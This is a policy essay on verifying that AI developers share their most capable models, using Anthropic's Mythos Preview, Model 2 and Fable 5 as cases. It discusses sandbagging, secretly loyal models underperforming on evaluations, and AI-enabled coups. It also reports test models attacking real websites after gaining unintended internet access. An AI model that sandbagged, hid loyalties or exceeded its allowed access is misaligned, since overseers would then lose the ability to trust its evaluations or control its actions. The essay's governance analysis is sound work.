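# Verifying that an AI developer shares its most capable model

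## What would have to be verified, and how capability can be held back

A capability-sharing rule is a law, contract or pledge that obliges a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) to let named outsiders use its most capable model. Supporters want to prevent any one company, or any faction inside a company or government, from having the strongest AI to itself. Verification means checking whether the developer complies. Outsiders can't directly see which models the developer has, so they have to infer this from the models it sells, documents and whatever access it grants.

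### Models and internal use

A current AI model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, the developer passes huge amounts of text and other data through the network and gradually adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. Running the trained model to answer a request is called inference. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. Most leading developers keep this file on their own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers without getting a copy of the weights.

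One training effort produces many weight files. The developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at intermediate stages. It then makes variants by fine-tuning, a shorter round of training for a particular task or manner of behaviour, or by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Capability also depends on the software around the weights. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, refers to AI systems rather than models because a system includes prompts and retrieval databases, which strongly influence what the weights can do.

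Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) drops "exclusively" and counts any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can buy the same model. The wider definition suits a sharing rule better, because the rule compares what staff can use with what outsiders can use, and the two will often overlap.

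### Why outsiders want access

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) makes the fullest case for sharing. It examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize control of a state. The systems it considers are far more capable than those of 2025 and surpass top human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. Forethought names three ways such systems would raise the risk of a coup: AI workforces openly loyal to one leader, AI systems with a hidden loyalty, and exclusive access by a few people to the strongest capabilities. A sharing rule is meant to address the last of these.

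If many parties had equally capable AI, they could keep one another in check. Forethought expects access to narrow instead, because rising costs leave fewer companies able to compete, AI that does AI research may let the leader pull away, and a government may merge projects into one. Inside the leading company, executives can demand unrestricted use that ordinary employees lack, and automation removes the researchers who would otherwise need access. Forethought cites Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI research is fully automated, software improvements alone would bring as much progress as three years at recent rates. A four-month delay in sharing would then give the leader an advantage roughly equal to the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. The case for strict sharing relies on this forecast, because a few months of exclusive use would confer much less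 power if progress stays gradual.

As a remedy, Forethought proposes sharing access by type of capability. Military research capabilities would stay within a small circle overseen by several government bodies, while cyber capabilities would go first to the people who secure critical systems. Employees and auditors would have access to AI research capabilities so that they could detect any hidden loyalty built into a model. The public would get access to capabilities for strategy and general intellectual work where possible. Otherwise, trusted parties (board members, auditors, legislators from several parties, foreign officials and journalists) would get the same level of access as the company's executives and the head of state. Before measuring anything, a verifier would need to know who was entitled to which capability.

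Brookings' *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* also argues for a rule, on competition grounds. Governments once required railroads, and later telegraph and telephone companies, to serve all customers without discrimination, and the paper argues that AI models are similarly essential to the businesses that build on them. That principle would forbid favouritism among customers but would not by itself oblige a developer to sell its best model to anyone. In a forum post, *Model access for third-parties* (1 July 2026), Cleo Nardo argues that external safety researchers, auditors and similar groups should have the same model access as the companies they study, because AI may soon do much of their work and weaker models would leave them far behind.

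Researchers in the field doubt that companies would share their most capable models without a rule, even though companies earn money by selling access. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only 20% expected public deployment. One participant predicted that developers would train a large model, keep it, and sell cheaper models distilled from it. Participants also said that the need for revenue, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting about capabilities could push the other way. Twenty answers are too few to support a reliable forecast, but they show that the expectation of withholding is not unusual among people who do this work.

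### The security objection

Someone may misuse or copy anything a developer shares. Forethought accepts this and weighs the risk of a coup against the risk of proliferation, the spread of dangerous capabilities to terrorists or hostile states. It strongly recommends against leaving a dangerous capability with only one actor, but accepts withholding some capabilities from everyone, provided that even senior insiders cannot bypass the restrictions.

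Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* objects that Chinese developers are only months behind American ones, that distillation of American models helps them stay close, and that cyber capabilities like those of Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 may soon reach criminals and intelligence services. A sharing rule would create more accounts from which someone could collect outputs for distillation. The danger is greatest where sharing means publishing the weights. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that a developer who publishes them can no longer revoke access or update the protections, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports. Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, answer that scrutiny of open models could entrench the largest companies. If access is through an API, the developer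 can log requests and close an account, but an authorised customer can still use the answers for distillation.

*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay on the AI Futures Notes blog, argues against delay. It says that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, has unclear effects in the medium term and is likely harmful in the long term, because society meets new capabilities late and in large jumps. Its author considers faster AI research by rivals "plausibly the biggest downside" of early release, but still guesses that the benefits outweigh it. The essay presents these judgements as tentative and has no measurements to support them.

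According to the commentary *What Should Be Done*, the US administration revoked public access to Fable, then Anthropic's latest frontier model, over security fears, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of US companies at the government's request. The commentary complains that nobody, including the administration, seemed to know what a developer had to do to win approval for a broad release. A developer under a sharing rule could therefore have a sincere security reason, or an official order, to release a model late or in restricted form. Because a difference between the internal and shared models doesn't by itself prove evasion, the rule has to fix in advance how large a difference it permits.

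### The claim as a formula

Let I(t) be the highest score that any model in working use inside the company at time t reaches on an agreed set of tasks, within an agreed budget of computing time, money and tools. Let S(t) be the highest score that the named outsiders can reach at time t on the same tasks and within the same budget. The simplest sharing claim is

I(t) − S(t) ≤ d

where d is the tolerance, the largest capability difference that still counts as compliance. A practical rule also permits a delay L between internal use and sharing, and then compares the model outsiders have today with the best one insiders had L days ago:

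I(t − L) − S(t) ≤ d

Suppose the tasks are scored out of 100, the tolerance d is 3 points and the lag L is 60 days. The company's best internal model scores 64 until 1 March, when the company starts using a new one that scores 70. Outsiders have a model that scores 62. On 15 April the difference is 8 points, but the company still complies because its best model 60 days earlier scored 64, which is only 2 points above the outsiders' model. From 30 April the score of 70 counts, and the company must offer outsiders a model that scores at least 67.

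Rearranging the second inequality gives the worst case that outsiders can face under full compliance:

I(t) − S(t) ≤ d + [I(t) − I(t − L)]

The bracket is whatever the developer gained during the last L days, so a permitted delay is a second tolerance whose size depends on the speed of progress. Nardo makes the same point with forecasts from the AI Futures model, a quantitative model of AI progress. In the forecast for June 2028, AI speeds up software research 2.8 times for insiders, 2 times for someone three months behind and 1.5 times for someone six months behind, with question marks on the last two numbers. For February 2029 the three figures are 84, 9 and 3.3. A three-month lag leaves outsiders at a disadvantage of about 1.4 to 1 in June 2028 and about 9 to 1 in February 2029. Nardo expects these numbers to overstate the difference, because outsiders will work in fields where AI helps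 less than it does in software research.

Neither d nor L can be zero. Training runs produce new checkpoints along the way, and the latest may already beat the model on sale before the developer has finished it, tested it or prepared it for customers. If d and L were zero, the developer would be in breach whenever training went well. Scores also vary from one run of a test to the next, so a d smaller than that variation would produce breaches by chance. Past practice suggests how long preparation takes. OpenAI reported six months of safety research and iteration before it released GPT-4. Forethought gives January to March 2024 as the period in which Anthropic developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which reached the public in June. OpenAI first demonstrated o3 in December 2024 and had not released it by the following April. An L of a few weeks would have put the developer in breach in all three cases.

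Restricting I(t) to models in working use keeps half-trained checkpoints out of the comparison, but it also gives the developer some control over when a model starts to count, because a company may describe a model as still in testing while its researchers rely on it. The list of privileged tasks in Charnock and colleagues gives a firmer test, under which a model that writes training data or does AI research counts as in use, whatever its official status. The date in the formula also matters because the benchmark moves. The Center for American Progress defines frontier models as ones that match or exceed today's most advanced models, so a certificate that a developer shared its best model in June does not show that it did so in September.

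Comparing a developer's internal model with the one it shares requires care in choosing both the tasks and the compute budget. An average over many subjects can hide a large gap in cyber offence, so a rule aimed at particular dangers needs a separate comparison for each. If both models score close to the maximum, a difference near zero is uninformative, and Charnock and colleagues note that two of the benchmarks they recommend for tracking AI research, RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, may be approaching that point. The budget matters because the same weights can produce very different scores. Forethought cites OpenAI's o1 model, whose score on the AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from around 20% to around 80% as OpenAI let it compute for longer. A matched evaluation, which gives both models the same tasks, tools, budget and scoring, isolates differences between the models. It leaves out the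 advantage of insiders who can in practice use a hundred times the budget, which a rule against concentrated power should presumably count as well.

### Identity and completeness

Two claims must be true before anyone can rely on these inequalities. The identity claim is that the model being served is the one the developer declared or an auditor tested. If it is false, S(t) is the score of some other model. The completeness claim is that the developer has no better model than the ones it declared. If it is false, I(t) is too low, and the difference looks smaller than it is.

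An identity claim is about a particular model, so a tester can check it by putting the same questions to the served model and a reference copy, or by comparing digital fingerprints of their weights. A mismatch shows that the two models differ. The completeness claim is that no undeclared model exists on any machine the developer owns or rents. Finding one would refute the claim, but testing the declared models can't confirm it. A verifier can only gather indirect evidence, for example by checking that the declared work accounts for all the computing capacity, or by asking people who would know. Verifiers also have to look beyond weight files, because a developer could declare every set of weights truthfully and still give its staff a much stronger system through better tools and prompts.

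Even when a developer declares its internal model, test scores can understate what that model can do. Scores depend on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and computing time that testers use to draw out a model's best performance, and poor elicitation lowers them. A developer has good reason to correct a low score for its shared model, because it makes the gap between the two models look larger, but no such reason to correct one for its internal model, which makes the gap look smaller. A model may also underperform deliberately, on its own or at its developer's instruction, which is called sandbagging. Forethought describes an extreme case in which leaders instruct a secretly loyal model to underperform on evaluations. A verifier should therefore put more effort into drawing out the internal model's best performance than the shared model's.

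### Five sources of an access gap

The access gap is the difference between what insiders and outsiders can do with a developer's models at a given time. Nardo lists five sources of the gap, in decreasing order of expected severity.

Under *non-release*, outsiders never get the best model, or only a few partners such as the military do. Nardo wrote that as of late June 2026 the most powerful internal models were not available to the public at any price. Selling distilled versions of a withheld model also counts as non-release, since customers get only a derivative of the best model and S(t) rises more slowly than I(t). Nardo called it plausible that the current generation would be the last to go on general sale. When a commenter asked how companies would then keep their revenue growing, Nardo put the chance at perhaps 10%, and said a model would count as being on general sale if the campaign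 group PauseAI UK could use it.

In a *deployment lag*, outsiders get the model months after the staff do. Nardo expects public models to lag 3 to 6 months behind the best internal ones, but this is one author's guess, and the post does not derive the range. The range is consistent with the earlier release histories and with that of Mythos. According to *Beware delaying public deployment*, Anthropic first deployed Mythos internally on 24 February 2026 and had not released it to the public four months later. Nardo thinks lags will grow as governments take a larger part in release decisions and models need more vetting, though companies short of revenue will push for earlier release. Until a model is released, outsiders cannot tell whether its release is delayed or will never happen.

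Safeguards such as refusal training and filters stop the public version from answering certain requests, while insiders may use a version without them. Nardo did not expect this to make much difference, because he had seen no complaints from external safety researchers. Several readers responded with complaints. One said that cyber safeguards had become "a huge issue" for research on controlling AI systems. Another, who does strategy research at Forethought, reported fairly frequent blocks during about five days with Fable, on work unrelated to cyber attacks. These are anecdotes from a handful of users, but they are some evidence that safeguards affected legitimate work.

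*Cost and rate limits.* A high price or a cap on requests may keep outsiders from using a model as heavily as the developer's staff do. Nardo believes philanthropic funders could cover the rising cost if developers sold access without a markup. The formula reflects this source only if the rule compares the budgets each side actually has.

*Elicitation.* Staff can fine-tune a model for their own tasks, and outsiders often cannot. Nardo expects this to have little effect, because a model tuned well for a company's internal work will also do similar outside work well. One commenter argued that fine-tuning and access to a model's internal workings matter much more for studying a model than for using it. A verifier studies the model, so restrictions that barely affect ordinary customers may keep the verifier's scores well below what staff can achieve.

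Safeguards, prices and limits on fine-tuning can all leave outsiders with less capability than the developer has, even when everyone knows the model exists. Outsiders can test for some of these restrictions from an ordinary account. When a developer withholds a model or delays its release, outsiders may not know the model exists, which raises the question of whether the developer has disclosed all its models.

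### What each verifier can see

| Verifier | Normally sees | Normally does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Reports the developer must file, and answers to questions the law lets it ask | Models and uses that no filing mentions |
| Rival with paid access | Outputs, prices, speed and refusals of the shared model | Internal models, and the weights behind the API |
| Appointed auditor | Models, documents and staff that the developer makes available | Anything outside the agreed scope |
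| The public | Announcements, published test results, and the products themselves | Nearly everything about internal use |

The public is the least able to check which models a developer has. METR, which evaluates AI models, observed in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that companies develop models in secret and announce them only on release. Some companies voluntarily disclose more, as Anthropic did in its reports on Mythos Preview and a model it labels Model 2. METR accepts that keeping a model's existence secret gives some protection against theft. Policymakers are not much better informed than the public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says both have limited knowledge of how companies develop and deploy the most advanced models, particularly those used internally, and gives trade secrets as one legitimate reason.

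A rival has the skill and motive to test the shared model thoroughly, and can estimate S(t) about as well as anyone. Its own research may also give it a fair idea of what a company with similar resources could have built by now. If the shared model is weaker than that, the rival has grounds only for suspicion, because it cannot observe I(t).

An appointed auditor can see the most, within limits that the developer helps to set. Charnock and colleagues recount that when METR reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, it received existing internal materials and questioned the company in writing and in conversation. But an auditor may not be free to disclose what it sees. In the discussion under Nardo's post, a METR employee said that the organisation had made no public statement about its actual level of access. That remark was later narrowed to exclude models on which METR had published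 evaluations. The employee guessed that if METR lacked the access it needed to an unannounced model, it would normally complain to the company and wait for the release before saying so in public. On those terms, an auditor could know of a better model for months while rivals and customers did not.

A regulator's legal powers determine what it can see, and these powers differ between California, New York, Illinois and the European Union. Charnock and colleagues suggest asking how internal models relate to public ones, what share of internal inference runs on the internal models, and how they score on a few benchmarks, with new scores at each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. Regular scores would let a regulator estimate I(t) for every model on the list, though the developer would still decide which models to list. Under a 60-day L, a model that the developer did not regard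 as a major update could also go into use just after one report and be overdue for sharing before the next.

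## Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Model 2: what a company's own reports reveal

Anthropic told the public twice in 2026 that it had a stronger model than those on general sale. In April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which only selected partners could use, and in August it disclosed an internal model it called Model 2. Dates and scores for both models are public, so outsiders can estimate how long others waited for access and how far behind they were. Nearly all of these figures come from Anthropic, which limits what outsiders can prove with them.

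### From internal use to public release

Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, according to the essay *Beware delaying public deployment*. The company announced the model on 7 April but decided not to release it publicly, as Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports. Anthropic said it was concerned that AI models had become better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls Mythos Preview the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2 to begin with no public release.

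Instead, Anthropic set up Project Glasswing, a programme that gave cybersecurity firms access so they could fix flaws in important software before attackers found them. Root.cz's *Anhropic poslal svoji AI k psychiatrovi*, a Czech report, names Apple and Microsoft among the companies with access. Anthropic left open whether and when others would get it. On 28 May it said that all customers would get models with comparable cyber capabilities in the coming weeks, and credited "swift progress" on safeguards, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with limits on what the public can ask of it, came out in June. Anthropic disclosed Model 2 on 14 August, when it published its *Risk Report* (2026), a 186-page assessment of the dangers of its models.

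| Interval | Days |
|---|---|
| First internal use of Mythos Preview (24 February) to the announcement of partner access (7 April) | 42 |
| First internal use of Mythos Preview to the release of Fable 5 (June) | at least 97 |
| Decision against public release (7 April) to the announced plan for a wide release (28 May) | 51 |
| Last day covered by the August report (15 July) to its publication (14 August) | 30 |

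Under a rule with a 60-day lag, Anthropic would have given the Glasswing partners access 18 days before the deadline and missed the deadline for the public by at least 37 days, assuming that Mythos Preview exceeded the older public models by more than the tolerance. Whether Anthropic would have complied therefore depends on whom the rule requires it to give access to. Glasswing resembles Forethought's proposal to give cyber capabilities first to the people who secure critical systems. But Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, so when Anthropic restricted it because of one dangerous skill, it also withheld the model's other skills from everyone outside the programme.

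Anthropic's researchers considered those other skills valuable. In March, before the announcement, the company polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview increased their output about fourfold. People are poor judges of their own productivity, so the figure is weak evidence of the model's effect. But the poll does support the early date of internal use, because researchers could hardly have answered without using the model.

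Outsiders had to take much of Anthropic's security case on trust. Mowshowitz did so because Anthropic had publicly demonstrated many bugs, and because some of the world's largest technology and security firms were cooperating with it and would have quickly noticed false claims. This is good evidence that Mythos Preview was dangerous, but not that it was Anthropic's best model.

### Model 1 and Model 2

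The August report covers two models that Anthropic had not previously described. Mowshowitz's review, *Anthropic Risk Report*, summarises Model 1 as broadly similar to Mythos Preview and its successor, Mythos 5, and not expected to be widely deployed inside or outside the company. Anthropic calls Model 2 "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" and a noticeable improvement for many internal tasks, but says the gain is smaller than the one from Claude Opus 4.6, its best model before Mythos, to Mythos Preview. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic自曝“私藏核武器”，Model 2比Mythos 5更强* (2026) that Anthropic also considers Model 2 stronger in some areas and weaker in others.

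Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that Anthropic's staff use both Mythos 5 and Model 2 heavily for coding, agentic work (longer tasks a model carries out by itself) and generating data. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) specifies that the data is for training AI. Charnock and colleagues count such use as internal deployment, so Model 2's capability belongs in I(t).

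On release, Anthropic wrote, "We do not currently have plans to release this model externally." It told Axios that Model 2 is one of many exploratory versions it trains and evaluates in its normal research process without intending to release them. This is plausible, since an engineer may train a variant to test a new method, find it useful and keep it for internal use without preparing it for customers. But a model that staff use heavily for coding and generating training data gives the company the same advantage whether it began as an experiment or a product.

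The word "currently" also matters, because plans can change. In April Anthropic decided against releasing Mythos Preview to the public, but 51 days later it announced a wide release of models with similar capabilities. 凤凰网 expects Model 2 to follow the same course. One reversal shows that stated plans are a poor guide to whether outsiders will eventually get access, though it doesn't establish a pattern. A verifier would need a date on which the obligation to share begins.

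For Model 2, that date would be the day staff started using it. If the clock had started as late as 15 July, the last day the report covers, a 60-day lag would have expired on 13 September. An earlier start would bring the deadline forward, possibly to before the public had heard of the model. Anthropic's report describes a review that precedes internal deployment. A regulator could start the clock when such a review is completed, since it produces a dated record at about the right moment.

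### Two measures of the same gap

Secondary accounts of the report give scores for three models on two measures. The first is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI created to combine results from many benchmarks into one number. Anthropic corrected the terminology in its *Claude Mythos Preview system card* (2026) to distinguish this "internal fork" from the public leaderboard, so their scores are not interchangeable. The second is CoBench, which tests models on research and development tasks from Anthropic's work.

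| Model | Internal capability index | CoBench |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 158.91 | 54.8% |
| Mythos 5 | 161.29 | 50.3% |
| Model 2 | 162.79 | 62.8% |

凤凰网 credits the index scores to prinz, a user of the social network X. Mowshowitz gives the CoBench scores and puts Model 2 about 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on the index, matching prinz's figures. The agreement makes a copying error less likely, but both accounts depend on Anthropic's testing.

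Model 2 scores 162.79 on the index, 1.50 points above Mythos 5's 161.29. Mowshowitz equates that lead to about a month of progress. On CoBench, Model 2 completes 62.8% of the tasks, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. That is a lead of 12.5 percentage points, or about 25% more tasks completed. Model 2's failure rate is 37.2%, compared with 49.7% for Mythos 5.

Under the sharing formula, Anthropic would comply on the index, with a gap of 1.5, but fail on CoBench, with a gap of 12.5. This calculation uses Mythos 5's scores as a generous estimate of what outsiders can reach through Fable 5, and the 3-point tolerance from the earlier example. The two tests use different units, so a rule would have to set a separate tolerance for each. The result also depends on which model is shared. If outsiders had only Mythos Preview, the index gap would grow to 3.88, which exceeds the tolerance, while the CoBench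 gap would shrink to 8.0.

Mythos 5 scores 4.5 points below Mythos Preview on CoBench, which looks odd because Mythos 5 is newer and scores higher on the index. The drop may be due to chance. If CoBench had 100 independent tasks and each model attempted each task once, the standard error of the difference between two models' scores would be about 7 points. A drop of 4.5 points would then be unremarkable, and even Model 2's lead of 12.5 points would be only suggestive. With 400 tasks, the standard error would be about 3.5 points, and the lead would be hard to attribute to chance. A regulator who receives a percentage therefore also needs to know how many tasks and attempts it is based on.

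Specialisation could explain why the two measures disagree about Model 2. Mowshowitz guesses that the index understates the model because Anthropic deliberately left out general skills that its internal role does not require. This fits the company's remark that Model 2 is weaker than Mythos 5 in some areas. CoBench measures research work directly, so it is more relevant than the index to a rule meant to stop one company from pulling ahead through AI research.

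Mowshowitz goes further and presumes that for internal purposes Model 2 is several releases ahead, because Anthropic compared its improvement with the very large jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. This inference is weak, because Anthropic said only that the new gain was smaller than that jump, so it could be modest. Converting index points into months is also uncertain. The LessWrong post *AI hallucinating misleading information* notes that capabilities grow faster than linearly over time in Anthropic's own figures, so a fixed number of points corresponds to less and less time.

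Accounts differ on what the 85% figure attached to CoBench means. 凤凰网 describes it as the success rate of Anthropic's human researchers on the same tests. If so, Mythos 5 was 34.7 points short of the researchers and Model 2 is 22.2 points short, a 36% reduction in the gap. If 85% is instead a warning threshold that Anthropic chose, these gaps show how close the models are to that threshold, not how they compare with humans. Anthropic's qualitative conclusion that its models have not replaced its research scientists and engineers, particularly the more senior ones, is consistent with either reading.

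### What Anthropic controlled

Anthropic selected the tests, ran them and decided which results to publish. It also controls the definitions used to interpret the results. The August report's contents include updated thresholds for both automated AI research and new biological and chemical weapons. *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), a Russian news article, says the second change loosened the threshold, which used to cover models that significantly help attackers and now covers only those that functionally replace scarce human expertise. Such revisions may be sensible in a voluntary policy as knowledge improves, but a developer subject to a sharing rule could use the same freedom to change the definitions after seeing its model's results.

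The threshold for automated research is a doubling of the pace of progress from before AI assistance. Anthropic says it has not reached this threshold, but it is less confident than in earlier reports because its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities" (quoted in Axios). On such tests, the measured gap between models can shrink while the real gap grows. CoBench still has room for higher scores at 62.8%, which is another reason to prefer it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), written with access to non-public data, finds it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

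Under this schedule, a new model can go unreported for months. SiliconANGLE reports that these documents appear every three to six months, and the August report covers events only up to 15 July. If staff had started using a new model on 16 July, the August report would have left it out, and the next one would appear between mid-November and mid-February, roughly 120 to 210 days after first use. Anthropic can publish sooner, as it did in April when partners were about to receive Mythos Preview, but an internal model has no launch to prompt an early report.

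Readers also see only part of the text. Anthropic's risk update on Mythos Preview says a passage may be redacted if it might help people misuse a model, or if it might reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify this. Technical employees, an internal Stress-Testing Team and some external reviewers can read the full version, and Anthropic asks reviewers to comment on whether the redactions are appropriate. These safeguards help against arbitrary redaction, but the size of a company's lead is commercially sensitive, so a developer could cite commercial sensitivity to remove the information that a sharing rule depends on. Mowshowitz notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with a role in governing Anthropic, had the authority to request an external review of the August report but had not done so.

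Mistakes can distort a self-report even when the company is honest. Anthropic disclosed in August that, from May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on its platforms for collecting human feedback. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* considers this the most serious matter in the report. According to the Russian article, a setting intended for employees had switched off both the filters and the logging, so the traffic never reached any monitoring system. The company's February report had not treated these platforms as a source of risk. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic then retroactively revised its assessment of non-novel chemical and biological weapons.

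Mowshowitz gives another example, in which models undergoing an evaluation had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and on three occasions attacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to search its old records. In a review of the February report, METR (2026) also found a small error of presentation, in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer to a staff survey as a negative one. None of these cases concerned a hidden model, but they show that a company's sincere statement about its own systems may be wrong for months. A sincere statement that it has listed every model in use could therefore be wrong too.

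As an unusual check on the August report, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to internal documents and asked it to judge the report's honesty. The model's review called the report mostly candid, but criticised one section for being more reassuring than the full record allowed and the report as a whole for omitting the most informative incident. Anthropic called the criticism fair and published it. This does not replace an independent review, because Anthropic developed the model and supplied the documents. The criticism about the omission is still valuable, because readers of the public text could not have known that anything was missing.

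### The incentive not to test

Anthropic reportedly did not run its full set of tests on Model 2 because it had no plan to release the model. Under present arrangements, this is a normal way to save staff time and computing power, since many pre-release tests exist to protect customers and the public and don't need to be run on every experiment. But if a rule depended on measured capability, a developer could comply by not fully testing a model.

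Suppose a regulator sets a tolerance of 5 points on CoBench and takes I(t) to be the highest score on file for any model in internal use. The public has the equivalent of Mythos 5, which scores 50.3%. If the developer has tested Model 2, which scores 62.8%, the gap is 12.5 points and the developer must share. If it has not, the highest score on file is Mythos Preview's 54.8%, so the gap is 4.5 points and the developer complies, although its staff have the same models in both cases.

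Testing the best internal model can raise I(t) but never lower it, so a developer who wants to avoid sharing gains nothing from a complete record. The developer could skip the test, run it on an early checkpoint, or make little effort to draw out the model's best performance. It could also report only a broad index on which a specialised model scores modestly. An inspector would struggle to prove bad faith, because the cost of testing could innocently explain each choice.

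This incentive has limits. A company needs to know which of its models does the best research, and Anthropic presumably runs CoBench for that reason. If managers didn't measure their strongest model, they would have to guess how to allocate expensive computing power and researchers' time. However, they might rely on informal judgement, which would meet their own needs but leave an inspector without a comparable score to check. There is no evidence that Anthropic limited its tests of Model 2 to hide anything. No sharing rule applied to it, and the company published scores on which the model looked strong.

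A rule could remove most of the benefit of not testing by requiring tests when a model is used internally instead of when its release is planned. Anthropic says it trains many exploratory versions, which is a fair objection to testing all of them, so the requirement might apply only once a model handles more than a set share of the company's internal work. The rule could then presume that any model above that share exceeds the tolerance until the developer submits a matched evaluation. The developer would have a reason to test promptly, because only a result within the tolerance would release it from the obligation to share. It might respond by spreading work over several variants, each below the limit, so the regulator would have to count closely related models together.

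### The value of a voluntary admission

Anthropic's defenders can reply that all this criticism relies on information the company volunteered. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of such reports, says that he was wrong and that Anthropic is revealing a lot it did not have to disclose, some of it alarming. Without the August report, outsiders would have known much less about the gap between Mythos 5 and the best internal model. Their one earlier clue came at the end of July, when Anthropic disclosed that its models had carried out real cyberattacks during tests and, as SiliconANGLE recalls, attributed one of the breaches to an unreleased model. That disclosure established that an unreleased model existed, and the August report added a comparison with Mythos 5 and an account of heavy use by staff.

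A company's admission that it has a better model than it sells is stronger evidence than a denial would be. The admission invites criticism and, under a sharing rule, could reveal a breach, so the company has less reason to invent such a model than to falsely deny having one. It does have some reason to invent one, since a reputation for having the best model attracts investors and recruits. But the scores and the description of internal use make it reasonable to accept that Model 2 exists and is better than Mythos 5 at some of Anthropic's work.

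The same report offers much weaker support for the claim that Anthropic has nothing better than Model 2. It covers models up to 15 July, and the company says it trains many versions it never intends to release. Mowshowitz's favourable judgement is conditional on Anthropic "not silently omitting the worst of it", which no reader of the public text can check.

A regulator would also have to be careful when comparing companies using voluntary reports, because a gap is visible only if the developer publishes the score of its best internal model. If the regulator acted only on published gaps, it would penalise that developer for its openness and favour a competitor that publishes nothing about its internal models. Anthropic would then have good reason to leave a model like Model 2 out of its next report.

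## Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra: when the public version is the same model with limits

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public on 9 June 2026, has the same weights as Mythos 5, which only vetted partners may use. Anthropic described Mythos 5 at the time as the most capable model it had trained, so anyone with an account could use the company's best weights, but not all of their capabilities. OpenAI made a similar arrangement in September with GPT-6 Astra, which carries out advanced hacking tasks for selected users but refuses to do so for the public.

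### One set of weights, several products

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the release's technical report, describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model. They differ in their classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests and block the main model from answering some of them. Anthropic already ran classifiers against chemical and biological weapons on its recent models. For Fable 5 it added classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation, and the development of frontier AI. Partners in Project Glasswing get Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted. Anthropic also planned a programme that would give biologists a third configuration of the model, with the biology and chemistry safeguards lifted and the cyber safeguards left on.

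The cyber check has two stages. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a language model that helps decide whether to block the conversation. In Anthropic's apps, a blocked request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, at the time the next most capable model on general sale, and the app notifies the user of the switch. The API by default returns a refusal with the category of reason. Customers can then have their software retry with another model, or they can opt in to automatic switching.

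Anthropic reported at launch that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. That figure covers all users, from novelists to security engineers, and a security engineer might trigger the classifiers in most sessions. Even if each fallback lowered a test score by 80 points, fallbacks in 5% of sessions would lower the average by only 4 points. A regulator who compared the two products on a typical mix of requests would therefore find almost no gap.

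Anthropic can also change the limits without changing the weights. Two days after the release, it replaced the safeguard on AI development, which had worked differently from the others, with one that switches to an Opus model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5 or Fable 5.1*, blocked biology requests later went to the newer Opus 5, while offensive cyber requests still went to Opus 4.8. Such changes alter S(t), the best score outsiders can reach, even when the model and its name stay the same.

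### Cyber results with and without safeguards

Anthropic ran its cyber tests on Mythos 5 with the safeguards off. ExploitBench measures how many of 16 steps towards a working attack a model completes when given 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The Firefox test requires the model to turn browser crashes into a full attack. OSS-Fuzz requires it to find and exploit flaws in open-source software without hints, and CyberGym requires it to reproduce known flaws from a description.

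| Test and measure | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, share of steps completed | 78% | 40% | 38 |
| Firefox 147, full working attack | 88.4% | 8.8% | 79.6 |
| OSS-Fuzz, able to write to memory or better | 32.4% | 18.2% | 14.2 |
| CyberGym, flaw reproduced at first attempt | 83.8% | 78.1% | 5.7 |

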